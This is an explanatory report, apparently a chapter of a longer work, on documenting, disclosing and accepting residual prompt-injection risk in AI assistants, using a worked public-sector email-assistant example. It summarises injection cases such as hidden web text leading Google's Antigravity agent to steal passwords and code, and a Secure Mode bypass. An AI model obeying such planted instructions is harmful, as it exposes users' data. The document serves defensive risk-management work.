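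The G7 list has seven clusters: metadata about the inventory itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. Several elements overlap with the record of a residual vulnerability:

- The description of each model covers its capabilities and limitations, and can include known weaknesses.
- The system's data flow can show which outside services it contacts.
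- Security controls can include protections against prompt injection and administrative measures.
- Security metrics can include a model's robustness to manipulation.
- Vulnerability referencing links to a database, partly to help users decide whether to deploy a model where there is a known risk.

The supplier of the email assistant could therefore record that the model is open to prompt injection, link to its test results and list the restricted search tool. Authors should enter "unknown" if they can't establish a model's version or hash, which encourages some honesty about gaps. Digital signatures and timestamps would let the public body confirm that it has the latest inventory and that nobody has altered it.

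However, the reader still has to work out what the parts could do together. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding an element for a system's autonomy and accepted that it could help people assess the impact of a compromise. It decided against the element, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways. A bill of materials could therefore list the same model and database for an assistant that sends its own replies and one that only drafts them, and the reader couldn't tell them apart unless the author explained the difference elsewhere. The group also warns that a bill of materials isn't sufficient by itself and needs to connect to security advisories and to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

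### Vulnerability status statements

A **VEX statement** (short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) can complement a bill of materials with a machine-readable declaration of whether a known vulnerability affects a product. If a product contains a software library with a known flaw but never runs the faulty part, the bill of materials alone would alarm customers. The supplier can use a VEX statement to declare the product "not affected" and give the reason. The other statuses are "affected", "fixed" and "under investigation".

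Like CVSS, VEX suits a flaw such as EchoLeak better than a model's general tendency to obey hidden instructions. The email assistant's status was "affected" before the redesign and still is, although an attack can now reach far less. The status will probably never be "fixed". A stranger can still manipulate the text of a draft, so "not affected" would be wrong even though the search tool blocks access to other people's files.

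A supplier can attach recommended actions to an "affected" status, and these could include a pointer to the full record. Without the record, an operator would see only a permanent warning, and staff soon learn to ignore such warnings.

### Security cases

A **security case** is a structured argument that a system is secure enough for a particular use. Its author states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Engineers have long used similar arguments, called safety cases, for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants.

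For the redesigned assistant, the main claim might be that a stranger can't use it to obtain another person's address. Three smaller claims would support this:

1. The search tool opens only the sender's own file, whatever the model requests. Code review and tests with forged senders could provide the evidence.
2. The parts of the file that the assistant can read don't contain anyone else's current address. An audit of the files could provide the evidence.
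3. Replies reach only the person whose file the assistant opened. Tests of the mail system could show that they go to the address on file, but not who is reading that mailbox.

None of these claims depends on how often the model obeys an attacker, so the argument would be just as strong if the rate were 100% instead of 5%. The exercise also shows that the second claim has no evidence yet, because nobody has audited the files, and that the third fails if someone has taken over the account. The director could ask for the audit before deciding, or the author could narrow the main claim to what the evidence supports.

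A security case takes more work than the other documents, and a neat argument can hide poor evidence. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) investigated a Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but it didn't identify the danger. Haddon-Cave found that many people had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, which undermined the work. The director should therefore ask someone who didn't write the security case to look for reasons its claims might be false.

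A one-page record, supported by the supplier's system card and bill of materials, is probably enough for a small service. A full security case makes more sense when a single failure could endanger someone's life, as one involving these case files may.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has tried to explain a residual vulnerability to ordinary users and administrators. On 13 February, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a warning label for riskier features and an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT. The company first offered the setting to organisations such as businesses and schools, and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June.

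Lockdown Mode limits the ways in which a manipulated ChatGPT could send private data to an attacker. It lets ChatGPT read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. It also switches off agent mode, the deep research tool and file downloads. Willison (2026) approves of these controls because they are deterministic and don't rely on an AI system that an attacker could also fool. They restrict external communication, which is one part of his "lethal trifecta". He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against a determined attempt to steal data.

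OpenAI describes that choice differently. It says most users don't need Lockdown Mode, which it designed for people at higher risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. Both descriptions can be true, since most people may never face a determined attacker. But users can't easily judge which group they belong to, because the announcement includes no attack success rate for ChatGPT with or without the setting.

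The help page is more informative about the remaining risks. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains that hidden instructions can still reach ChatGPT through a stored web page or an uploaded file and make its answers wrong. Data could also escape through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The setting does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. People with personal accounts can switch the setting off for a single chat, and an attacker might try to persuade them to do so.

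Administrators of managed workspaces have more to decide, because Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable all their apps. OpenAI sorts the actions that apps can take by how easily data could leak through them:

- **High risk.** This covers any use of an untrusted app, and any action in a trusted app that changes something an outsider might see. OpenAI recommends against both.
- **Medium risk.** This covers reading data through a trusted app, searching an index that administrators manage, and making changes that only trusted people can see. OpenAI advises caution.

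There is no low-risk category. It is useful to distinguish changes by who can see them, because an attacker can obtain data without receiving a message. If ChatGPT can edit a calendar that outsiders can view, it could leak a password in a meeting title. An administrator who knows this can check who has access to each calendar before allowing ChatGPT to edit it.

### The "Elevated Risk" labels

OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features of ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser, such as the setting that gives Codex access to the internet. Developers see the label on the screen where they would turn that access on, so they can read what changes, what the risks are and when the access is appropriate before they decide.

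According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the label marks a feature that introduces risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, most commonly prompt injection. The label has only one level, so it can't show that access to a single trusted website is less dangerous than access to the whole internet. OpenAI may remove a label once it judges that safeguards have reasonably mitigated the risk. It has not published a threshold for this, so customers can't tell from a label's removal how much the risk has fallen.

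The labels and help pages cover the weakness, some of the consequences, the controls and the actions administrators should take. Unlike the record for the email assistant, they don't include test evidence, an estimate of likelihood or a review date. A company that uses Codex would have to add these itself, along with the worst consequence for its own code and data.

The label also has a contractual meaning that users could easily miss. OpenAI's standard representations and warranties for generally available services don't cover labelled features, and OpenAI advises users to turn these features on only if they understand and are comfortable with the additional risks. In a company, the person who sees that advice may be a developer who wants Codex to look up documentation and has no authority to accept the risk on the company's behalf.

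## Who may accept the risk, and on what terms?

Once the director in charge of casework has the record of the email assistant's remaining weaknesses, she must decide how to handle them. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* lists the four usual options: avoid the risk, reduce it, transfer it, or accept it.

An operator who accepts the risk of an ordinary software flaw often does so only until the supplier issues a patch. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so the operator's acceptance of that risk may last as long as the system runs, unless the decision has an end date.

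### The four options without a patch

**Avoiding** a risk means changing the plan so that the harm can't happen. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of not using AI on highly sensitive personal data when the risk of a breach can't be reduced enough. Avoidance can also be partial. The public body in the invented example avoided one risk by removing the assistant's web tool, and it could also keep its most sensitive files out of the assistant's reach.

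**Reducing** a risk means adding controls that lower its likelihood or its consequences. With prompt injection, some risk will remain, and the director still has to accept or avoid it.

**Transferring** a risk means arranging for someone else to bear it, usually through insurance or outsourcing. OWASP AI Exchange also lists transfer learning and federated learning as ways to transfer risk, which is odd because they are ways of training a model and don't make anyone else answerable for the harm.

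Accepting a risk means bearing the possible loss without further action. OWASP AI Exchange recommends this when the cost of treating the risk would exceed the potential harm, for example when an attacker could reconstruct only data that is already public. That comparison is much harder when someone else would bear the loss.

The director can decide when to avoid using a language model by asking, as David C of the NCSC does, whether the system's security can tolerate the remaining risk. To apply this test, the director can assume that an attack has succeeded. The original assistant clearly fails, because a stranger could reach every case file. The redesigned assistant passes for some files but fails for others, because the public body could tolerate a misleading draft but not one that contains the current address of someone in hiding.

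### Who decides under four regimes

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018) is for US federal agencies. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) applies to all British defence projects that include AI. The EU AI Act sets legal duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk.

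| Regime | Who decides | Main limit on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The risk owner, whom the organisation identifies | The organisation's own criteria for acceptable risk |
| SP 800-37 | A senior "authorizing official", who can't delegate the decision | The agency's risk tolerance |
| JSP 936 | The risk owner, with approval from more senior people as ethical risk rises | A ban on AI where the risk is too great |
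| EU AI Act | The developer, which the Act calls the provider | A duty to reduce risk through design as far as technically feasible |

ISO/IEC 27001 requires risk owners to approve the plan for treating a risk and to accept the residual risk. An identified person therefore makes the decision, but the organisation decides how much risk is acceptable. A public body could follow the standard and still accept a risk that its residents would find intolerable. OWASP describes ISO/IEC 27001 as focused on controls and the AI Act as more outcome-based, and advises organisations to add processes that show they have reduced their risks sufficiently.

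SP 800-37 makes one official explicitly responsible for accepting the risk. After consulting the agency's senior risk manager, that official either authorises the system, usually with conditions and an end date, or refuses. SP 800-37 also covers a standard system that an agency deploys at several sites. The official responsible for developing it authorises the common version, and an official at each site separately decides whether to accept the risk of using it there. The same division would suit AI products. A supplier can approve release 2 of the email assistant, but a public body would still have to decide whether to connect it to its case files.

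### The Ministry of Defence's rules

The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Under paragraph 81, designers "should" minimise the adversarial attack surface as far as is reasonably practicable, but the risk owner "must" be told about all remaining known vulnerabilities, so only the reporting is compulsory.

Two later paragraphs cover models that pass from one team to another. Paragraph 165 requires every model for real-world use to come with enough information for users to understand the risk. The information should include the model's assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses. Before anyone reuses a model, even a retrained one, paragraph 166 requires the risk owner to be satisfied that they have enough of this information to understand the risk.

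ETSI's standard makes the developer responsible for informing the operator, but paragraph 166 also makes the risk owner responsible for finding out. Suppose another unit wants to use the aerial classifier over snow, but the classifier's record covers only 20 test flights over desert. The risk owner can't yet meet this requirement and would have to commission new tests or do without the classifier.

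In paragraph 206, the Ministry of Defence uses "assurance risk" to mean the risk that AI is too complex or unpredictable for its developers to show convincingly that it will behave acceptably. The Ministry forbids the use of AI where that risk is too great, but sets no numerical threshold. It also warns that some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable, and that ignoring this could sacrifice AI's benefits unnecessarily. A known weakness is therefore not in itself a reason to refuse a system.

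The level of approval required depends on how serious the residual ethical risk is. A major defence organisation, such as one of the armed services, can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a department-wide body. Severe or critical risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary, who is one of the ministry's most senior officials, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

Teams rate the residual risk on the assumption that the controls work as intended, so a team that is too optimistic about its controls will rate the risk too low and may need approval only from someone more junior. The email assistant, for example, would look safe if its assessor assumed that caseworkers catch every planted detail, but nobody has measured how often they do.

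The Ministry of Defence calls JSP 936 an ideal end state in many ways, because many of its supporting tools were still in development in 2024. Each major defence organisation has now appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. When an AI system moves from development to operational use, the officer in the receiving organisation must understand and accept the risk.

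### The EU AI Act

Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, requires the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, to be "judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*). Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. They must then add controls, where appropriate, for the risks they can't eliminate, and give operators information and, where appropriate, training. A provider therefore can't use a warning in place of a feasible safeguard.

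Two other articles connect this duty to adversarial attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities, with measures suited to the circumstances and the risks. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any known circumstances that could affect it.

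The EU AI Act doesn't define "acceptable". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the European Commission's original approach unworkable and supported amendments that would let providers consider reasonableness, costs and benefits. The final text replaced the original draft's "any" residual risk with the "relevant" residual risk from each hazard, which leaves providers more room for judgement. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* concludes that providers need further guidance.

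They also have more time. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. An assistant that only answers letters may never fall under these duties, but one that helps decide who receives public benefits probably would.

### How the risk changes hands

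Four organisations or people handle the email assistant's weakness before it can harm anyone, and each has different knowledge and powers.

| Who | What they know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model was trained and how often test attacks succeed | The model |
| Supplier of the assistant | Which tools the model can use | The tools and their limits |
| Public body | What is in the files and who writes in | Which files the assistant can open, and whether it runs at all |
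| Caseworker | What one draft contains | That draft |

The people at the end of this chain have the least power to reduce the risk. If the model developer and the supplier each pass on a warning without reducing the risk, the risk falls to a caseworker who has two minutes to check a draft. If she misses an address and her managers blame her, they have treated her as the risk owner, although she can't slow the queue or switch the assistant off.

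The decision can also fall to someone who has the authority to accept the risk but doesn't know enough about it. A director who has only a one-line warning from the supplier can sign an acceptance, but she can't know what she is accepting. OWASP AI Exchange advises customers to ask suppliers how they reduce a risk. If the answer remains unclear, the customer can accept the risk, add its own safeguards or refuse to deal with that supplier. Accepting the risk is the weakest of these choices, and paragraph 166 would not allow a risk owner in British defence to do so without the necessary information.

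To prevent such gaps, the Ministry of Defence requires organisations to identify who is responsible for each factor that affects the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. It also rejects the idea that a system's operator is solely responsible for its behaviour. For the email assistant, the supplier should be responsible for the search tool, a casework manager for the time staff have to check drafts, and the director for the decision to run the service.

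### Can an operator accept a risk for other people?

The former wife in the example has not agreed to the use of the assistant and may not know it exists. She gains little from faster replies to other people but could suffer the worst harm. She also can't easily avoid the risk, because the public body needs to keep a file on her.

Public bodies often have to make decisions like this. A council that builds a road exposes people to traffic without asking each of them, and staff who answer letters by hand also make mistakes. NIST explicitly includes risks to individuals among those an authorising official considers. When AI replaces human decisions, the Ministry of Defence allows teams to argue that the risk is no greater than before. The director should therefore find out how often staff disclosed an address by mistake before they had the assistant. If they almost never did, this argument would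 not support using it.

An operator can probably decide to run a service that puts other people at some risk, but it can't consent on their behalf. The former wife could still complain or claim compensation after a leak. Data protection law in Britain and the EU also limits what the director can decide alone. Before using the assistant, the public body has to assess its impact if it is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and consult the regulator if the risk would remain high despite the safeguards.

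The people affected can also take part in the decision. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* argued that stakeholders should be more involved in judging what is acceptable. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to identify everyone a system affects, including civilians, and to assess its impact on each group. The public body could consult a domestic abuse charity, which may know of methods the testers have not considered. It could also let any resident keep their file out of the assistant, so that those most at risk would not have to rely on the director's judgement.

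### Contracts and insurance

A contract can require the supplier to compensate the public body for a leak. That might cover the cost of an investigation or a legal claim, but it would not make the leaked address secret again. The public body would still be answerable to the person whose address was leaked. Suppliers can also limit what they promise, as OpenAI does for its "Elevated Risk" features.

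Contracts are more useful for obtaining information and control. The public body could require reports of known weaknesses, notice before any change of model, and permission to run its own tests. The Ministry of Defence recommends that contracts cover support throughout a system's life, including access to data, algorithms and models. A small public body may not have the bargaining power to get all this from a large developer. If so, it should treat the missing information as a reason to restrict the system.

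Insurance also covers only financial loss, and it may no longer cover losses that involve AI, because some insurers introduced exclusions for AI in 2025 and 2026. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026 to exclude claims arising from generative AI. Under a clause like this, an insurer might refuse a claim about a leaked address because the assistant wrote the draft, even though a caseworker sent it.

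A separate policy for cyber incidents or professional errors might still pay, depending on its wording. The director should describe the assistant to the insurer and get a written answer about whether the policy covers it. Until then, she should assume the public body would bear the whole cost.

### Conditions on acceptance

The decision to accept a risk depends on evidence that can become outdated. NIST therefore lists events that can require a new decision, including significant changes to a system, new information about threats, changes in the supply chain and the appointment of a new authorising official. A new official has to review the evidence and explicitly accept the risk. If the director of casework leaves, her successor should do the same.

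Three of these events are particularly important for an AI system:

- **A new model version.** The Ministry of Defence requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after an update, because a model can lose an old ability while it gains a new one. A supplier can also replace a rented model without any action by the operator, so the operator needs notice.
- **A new tool or source of text.** This adds paths that the director had not seen when she accepted the risk.
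- **A new attack.** Someone may publish a method that works much better than the ones the testers tried. The old success rate then no longer shows how vulnerable the system is, although nothing inside it has changed.

NIST allows agencies to drop the end date if they monitor a system well enough to keep reassessing the risk. Dropping it would be unwise for the email assistant. Its log records when the search tool refuses to open another person's file, but a draft that reveals an address from the sender's own file would look like any other draft. With a fixed end date, the director has to review the evidence again even if nobody has noticed a problem.

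The operator also needs a plan for stopping the system. The Ministry of Defence requires organisations to halt a system safely if its ethical risks become unacceptable, and to keep it out of use until the right people have reviewed it. The operator can stop the email assistant safely only if enough staff are available to answer emails without it. Otherwise, the director will be under pressure to keep it running after a warning.

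### The decision on the email assistant

In the invented example, the assessor's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of a leak in 12 months comes to about 5% to 11% over six months, if the risk is constant. That is a high chance of a leak that could put someone's life in danger, even though the assessor's term, "highly unlikely", sounds reassuring. The director decides she can't accept it without further restrictions.

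The largest unknown is how many files contain someone else's current address. Staff could check a random sample of 300, but even if they found none, about 1% of the 12,000 files, or 120, could still contain one. Checking every file would take 1,000 hours at five minutes each. The director therefore lets the assistant start with the files staff have already checked, and staff add more as time allows.

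| Part of the decision | What the director decides |
|---|---|
| Refused | The assistant may not open a file that staff have not checked. It may not open the file of anyone who has asked to opt out or whose address is confidential. Staff answer these emails themselves. |
| Accepted | A stranger may manipulate the text of a draft based on a checked file. Someone who takes over a resident's email account may receive information from that resident's file. |
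| New control | Ordinary code blocks every file that staff have not marked as checked. It removes the mark when anyone adds a document from a person other than the sender. |
| Monitoring | Staff review refused searches every week. A manager plants 60 test drafts a month, each containing an address that should not be there, and the mail system blocks them from going out. |
| Reasons to stop at once | A confirmed leak, or more than three missed test drafts in a month. |
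| Reasons to decide again | A new model version, tool, source of text, relevant attack or director. |
| End date | Six months after signature. The assistant then switches off unless the director signs again. |
| Authority | Any casework manager can stop the assistant. Only the director can restart it. |

The restrictions cover the most dangerous cases the public body knows about. They don't protect a resident whose former partner has taken over her email account if she hasn't told anyone there that she is in danger. Staff replying by email without the assistant could disclose the same information, so the director decides that this risk alone does not justify giving up the service.

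Another director could reasonably refuse the assistant, especially if staff already answer most emails on time. The assistant would also save little work if the checks showed that many files contain other people's addresses. In that case, the director should switch it off rather than relax the checks.

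## Do the warnings reach those who need them?

The director could set terms for the email assistant because she had a full record of its weaknesses. An operator who relied on what suppliers publish would struggle to compile a similar one, and might not know what was missing.

### What suppliers publish

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, searched public sources for information about 30 widely used agents, up to the end of 2025. They looked for eight safety items per agent, on subjects such as guardrails, sandboxing and outside testing, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 (56%). The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and there was no information about third-party tests for 23 agents.

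The gaps were largest for enterprise agents, which would include the email assistant. Staufer and colleagues found no information on 66% of the safety items for these agents, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Suppliers of enterprise agents focused on compliance and data security instead. HubSpot, for example, had an outside company test the security of its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results, so customers can't tell how often an attack succeeds.

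A lack of public information doesn't prove that nobody ran tests, since suppliers may share results with customers under contract. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

The developers of the underlying models have also become less open, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The score covers much more than security, and the 2025 edition added new companies and criteria, so the fall doesn't show that the same companies disclosed 18 points less. More relevant here, the index found that companies tended to publish risk evaluations but said too little about how they had done them. An attack success rate is hard to use unless the reader knows the attacker's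 goal and number of tries.

### What practitioners know

Even a detailed warning is of little use to someone who doesn't understand the attack. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who worked with AI. Of these, 82% said they knew about machine learning, but only 28.7% said they knew about attacks on it.

Of the people Grosse and colleagues asked, 17.3% said that someone had circumvented their AI systems or workflows. When asked what had happened, only five described attacks on machine learning, and two of those doubted that anyone had acted deliberately. The clearest case was poisoning by insiders. A partner company's employees, who labelled training data and felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the work. Other people described data breaches, botnets or stolen computing power. In interviews for *Industrial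 practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues had already found that practitioners often confused attacks on machine learning with unrelated threats.

People who knew more about these attacks were more concerned about them, but those who dismissed an attack often had a sensible reason. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders had no access to the training data.

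The survey came before most organisations used language models, and it didn't ask about prompt injection. There is little newer evidence. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks. A background in machine learning made no clear difference. With so few people and six separate comparisons, the security result could be due to chance. If it is real, the engineers who build a system may be less likely than its security team to see why a warning matters.

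Buyers also have trouble seeing what they have bought. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, reports a survey of 18 participants at their workshop, from 13 organisations in government and industry. About 14 (78%) said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and about five (28%) said it had changed suppliers because of problems with trust or compliance. People who attend a workshop on supply chain security probably know more about the subject than most, so visibility elsewhere may be worse.

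### How suppliers answer reports

Outside researchers find many of these weaknesses, and operators are more likely to hear about them if the supplier accepts the report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies.

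Companies that did mention AI were most willing to accept reports of weaknesses that resemble ordinary security flaws. All nine that mentioned access to other people's data accepted reports of it. For prompt injection, ten accepted reports and four refused them. For jailbreaks, three accepted and eight refused. Companies gave several reasons for refusing:

- The model was behaving as expected (seven companies).
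- The report didn't show enough harm (eight).
- Nobody could reproduce the problem reliably (five).
- The company couldn't patch it (two, including OpenAI).

Google's Antigravity is a coding tool with an agent that can browse the web. In November 2025, researchers showed that hidden text on a web page could make it steal a user's passwords and code. Johann Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* that he had reported some of the tool's weaknesses in May to Windsurf, whose code Google later licensed and used for Antigravity.

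Google classed one report as intended behaviour, according to Willison. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a disclaimer about the risks. After researchers began sending reports, Google also published a list of known issues that included data theft and code execution through prompt injection. Researchers can't claim a reward for reporting issues on that list.

Researchers at Pillar Security later found another flaw in Antigravity that let an attacker run code on a user's computer even in Secure Mode, because one type of tool call bypassed the mode's check. They reported it on 6 January 2026, and Google patched it on 28 February and paid a reward, according to CyberScoop. Attackers could exploit this flaw through prompt injection too, but Google could fix it in ordinary code.

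Each type of response leaves the operator in a different position.

| Supplier's response | What the operator learns | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE entry | Which product has the flaw and how severe it is | Check whether it is affected, then install the fix or a workaround |
| Listed known issue | That the weakness exists and the supplier knows about it | Switch off the feature or limit its access, often without knowing when a repair will come |
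| Warning in the documentation | That a type of attack is possible | Decide whether to use the feature, if the right person reads the warning |
| "Intended behaviour" | Nothing, unless the researcher publishes the reply | Treat the weakness as permanent and restrict what the product can reach |

techUK (2025) published an argument that the CVE process will not work for AI threats. That is too broad, since the process worked for EchoLeak, although it is a poor fit for a model's general tendency to obey hidden instructions.

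"Intended behaviour" can be a more useful reply to a vulnerability report than "known issue", because an operator who sees it knows not to wait for a repair. But suppliers send the reply only to the researcher. Operators who know about the vulnerability can act without the supplier. Willison advises them to give coding agents credentials only for accounts that are separate from live systems and have strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little.

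### Disclosure without a patch date

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and keeps it secret while the supplier prepares a patch. The researcher then publishes the details, often after an agreed period such as 90 days. The publication date gives the supplier a deadline, and the delay means operators have a fix to install when attackers learn about the flaw.

Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so operators may never hear about a weakness if the researcher waits for one before publishing. Publishing after 90 days without a fix gives attackers a method that may still work.

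Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually implement a fix once they know about a jailbreak. The fix may be incomplete, because blocking one technique doesn't block the next, so it is misleading to tell an operator only that the jailbreak is "fixed". A supplier who has blocked the reported text should also say whether anyone tried rewording it, and how often the new versions worked.

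It is also harder to establish what the flaw is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that weaknesses in machine learning can be difficult to identify precisely but easy to exploit. A developer who receives a report needs to know the model, its version and how the researcher accessed it, because the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

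Attacks that work on several suppliers' models are harder to report. A researcher who finds a hidden instruction that works on models from five companies has to find five reporting channels and fill in five different forms. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. If she tells only one company, the other four may never hear, because there is little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. If she tells all five and one publishes the attack before the others have fixed it, the others' customers are exposed. Developers also can't update copies of an open model that other people have downloaded and changed.

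### Proposals for reporting flaws, and what followed

Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a broader system in 2025. Their main demands, as Piao and colleagues summarise them, are standard reports, legal protection for researchers, and a way to relay reports along the supply chain. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a similar system, in which a coordination centre could tag each report with the models and types of harm involved and send it to organisations that subscribe to those tags. For example, Meta might subscribe to reports on one of its Llama models, and a government agency to all reports about cyber security.

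Longpre and colleagues next built FLARE-AI, which implements part of this. People reporting a flaw first state whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI directs anyone with such material to the proper authorities, because even holding it as evidence may be illegal. Everyone else answers six required questions and any optional ones they choose. The software then produces a machine-readable report, which the researcher can send to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once.

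Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the coordination body CERT, among others. Several of these organisations have committed to receiving reports through the system. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

Progress on the other proposals is uneven. Piao and colleagues found some legal protection for researchers in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of those that didn't. Britain's NCSC and AI Security Institute supported reward programmes for people who find ways around a model's safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Professional Security notes that they also warned that a company needs processes to handle the reports before it invites them. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper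 and Gleave still thought researchers had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks.

FLARE-AI also does little for operators directly. It sends reports to developers, agencies and databases, so the public body in the invented example would hear about a new attack only if one of them passed the warning on. Tagged subscriptions could fix this if operators were allowed to join. The public body could then receive warnings about the model behind its assistant without depending on the supplier.

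### How much should anyone publish?

The detail that lets an operator test for a weakness also helps an attacker exploit it. There are three broad policies.

**Full publication** means releasing the method, including working examples. The best argument for it is that all operators and suppliers learn of the method at the same time and can check their own systems. It also puts pressure on suppliers. Rehberger's private report to Windsurf didn't keep the weaknesses out of Antigravity, whereas Google began to document them after a burst of new reports. The main objection is that a working example helps attackers immediately, while operators may need weeks to redesign a system. Without a patch, the example may also stay useful for years. Supporters can answer that attackers often find the same method themselves, but that is less convincing when the attacker has little skill, like the man writing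 about his parking permit.

**Tiered disclosure** gives the working details to suppliers and operators, and a general warning to everyone else. This lets those who can reduce the risk run proper tests first. But a popular model may have many thousands of business customers, and an attacker can become one. A central store of unpatched weaknesses would also be a target, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. FLARE-AI avoids this by not keeping reports. Longpre and colleagues add that small developers may find it harder than large ones to connect to such a system, and small operators probably would too.

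Announcing a weakness that nobody can fix and no attacker has found may create its first victims, so the case for silence is stronger than it first appears. But operators who know about a weakness can reduce harm without a fix. The public body would have had no reason to restrict its assistant's search tool if it had believed the model was reliable. Silence also means that the operator is expected to accept a risk only the supplier knows about.

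Much of this disagreement is about the exact wording of attacks, which a risk owner rarely needs. The record for the email assistant gave the director the weakness, the success rate, the consequences and the controls without including any attack text. Suppliers can publish that kind of information with little benefit to attackers, who already know that prompt injection exists. Working examples are better shared only with suppliers and testers at first. An agreed review date would stop the restriction from becoming permanent.

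A new type of attack is harder to disclose safely, because even a general description may be enough for a skilled person to recreate it. A short delay is reasonable if the affected suppliers use it to add safeguards. After that, further delay puts operators who haven't been told at a disadvantage.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that a malicious actor is known to have exploited. They must send an early warning to the national response team and the EU's cyber security agency within 24 hours of learning about it, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

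The Act requires a final report 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available. The measure need not be a patch, so restricting a tool or adding a filter could count. The legal definition of a vulnerability includes any weakness or susceptibility that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to cover prompt injection. Nobody has yet settled how the definition applies to a model's general tendency to obey hidden instructions.

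However, only an attack triggers the duty. If the supplier of the email assistant finds in testing that its model follows 5% of hidden instructions, it doesn't have to report this under Article 14. If it learns that the man has used the assistant to obtain his former wife's address, it probably does. The duty falls on the supplier, as the manufacturer, but the evidence would be in the public body's log, so the public body would have to tell the supplier first. The Act covers products and the remote services they depend on, so an assistant sold purely as an online service may fall outside it.

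Most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027, and two of them concern weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. Products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. No supplier could meet this requirement literally for an assistant that reads strangers' emails, so much will depend on how regulators treat the risk assessment. Manufacturers must also tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances that could lead to significant cyber security risks. For products the Act covers, this would make a warning about prompt injection compulsory before the first attack, but the Act doesn't require the warning to include the attacks' success rate.
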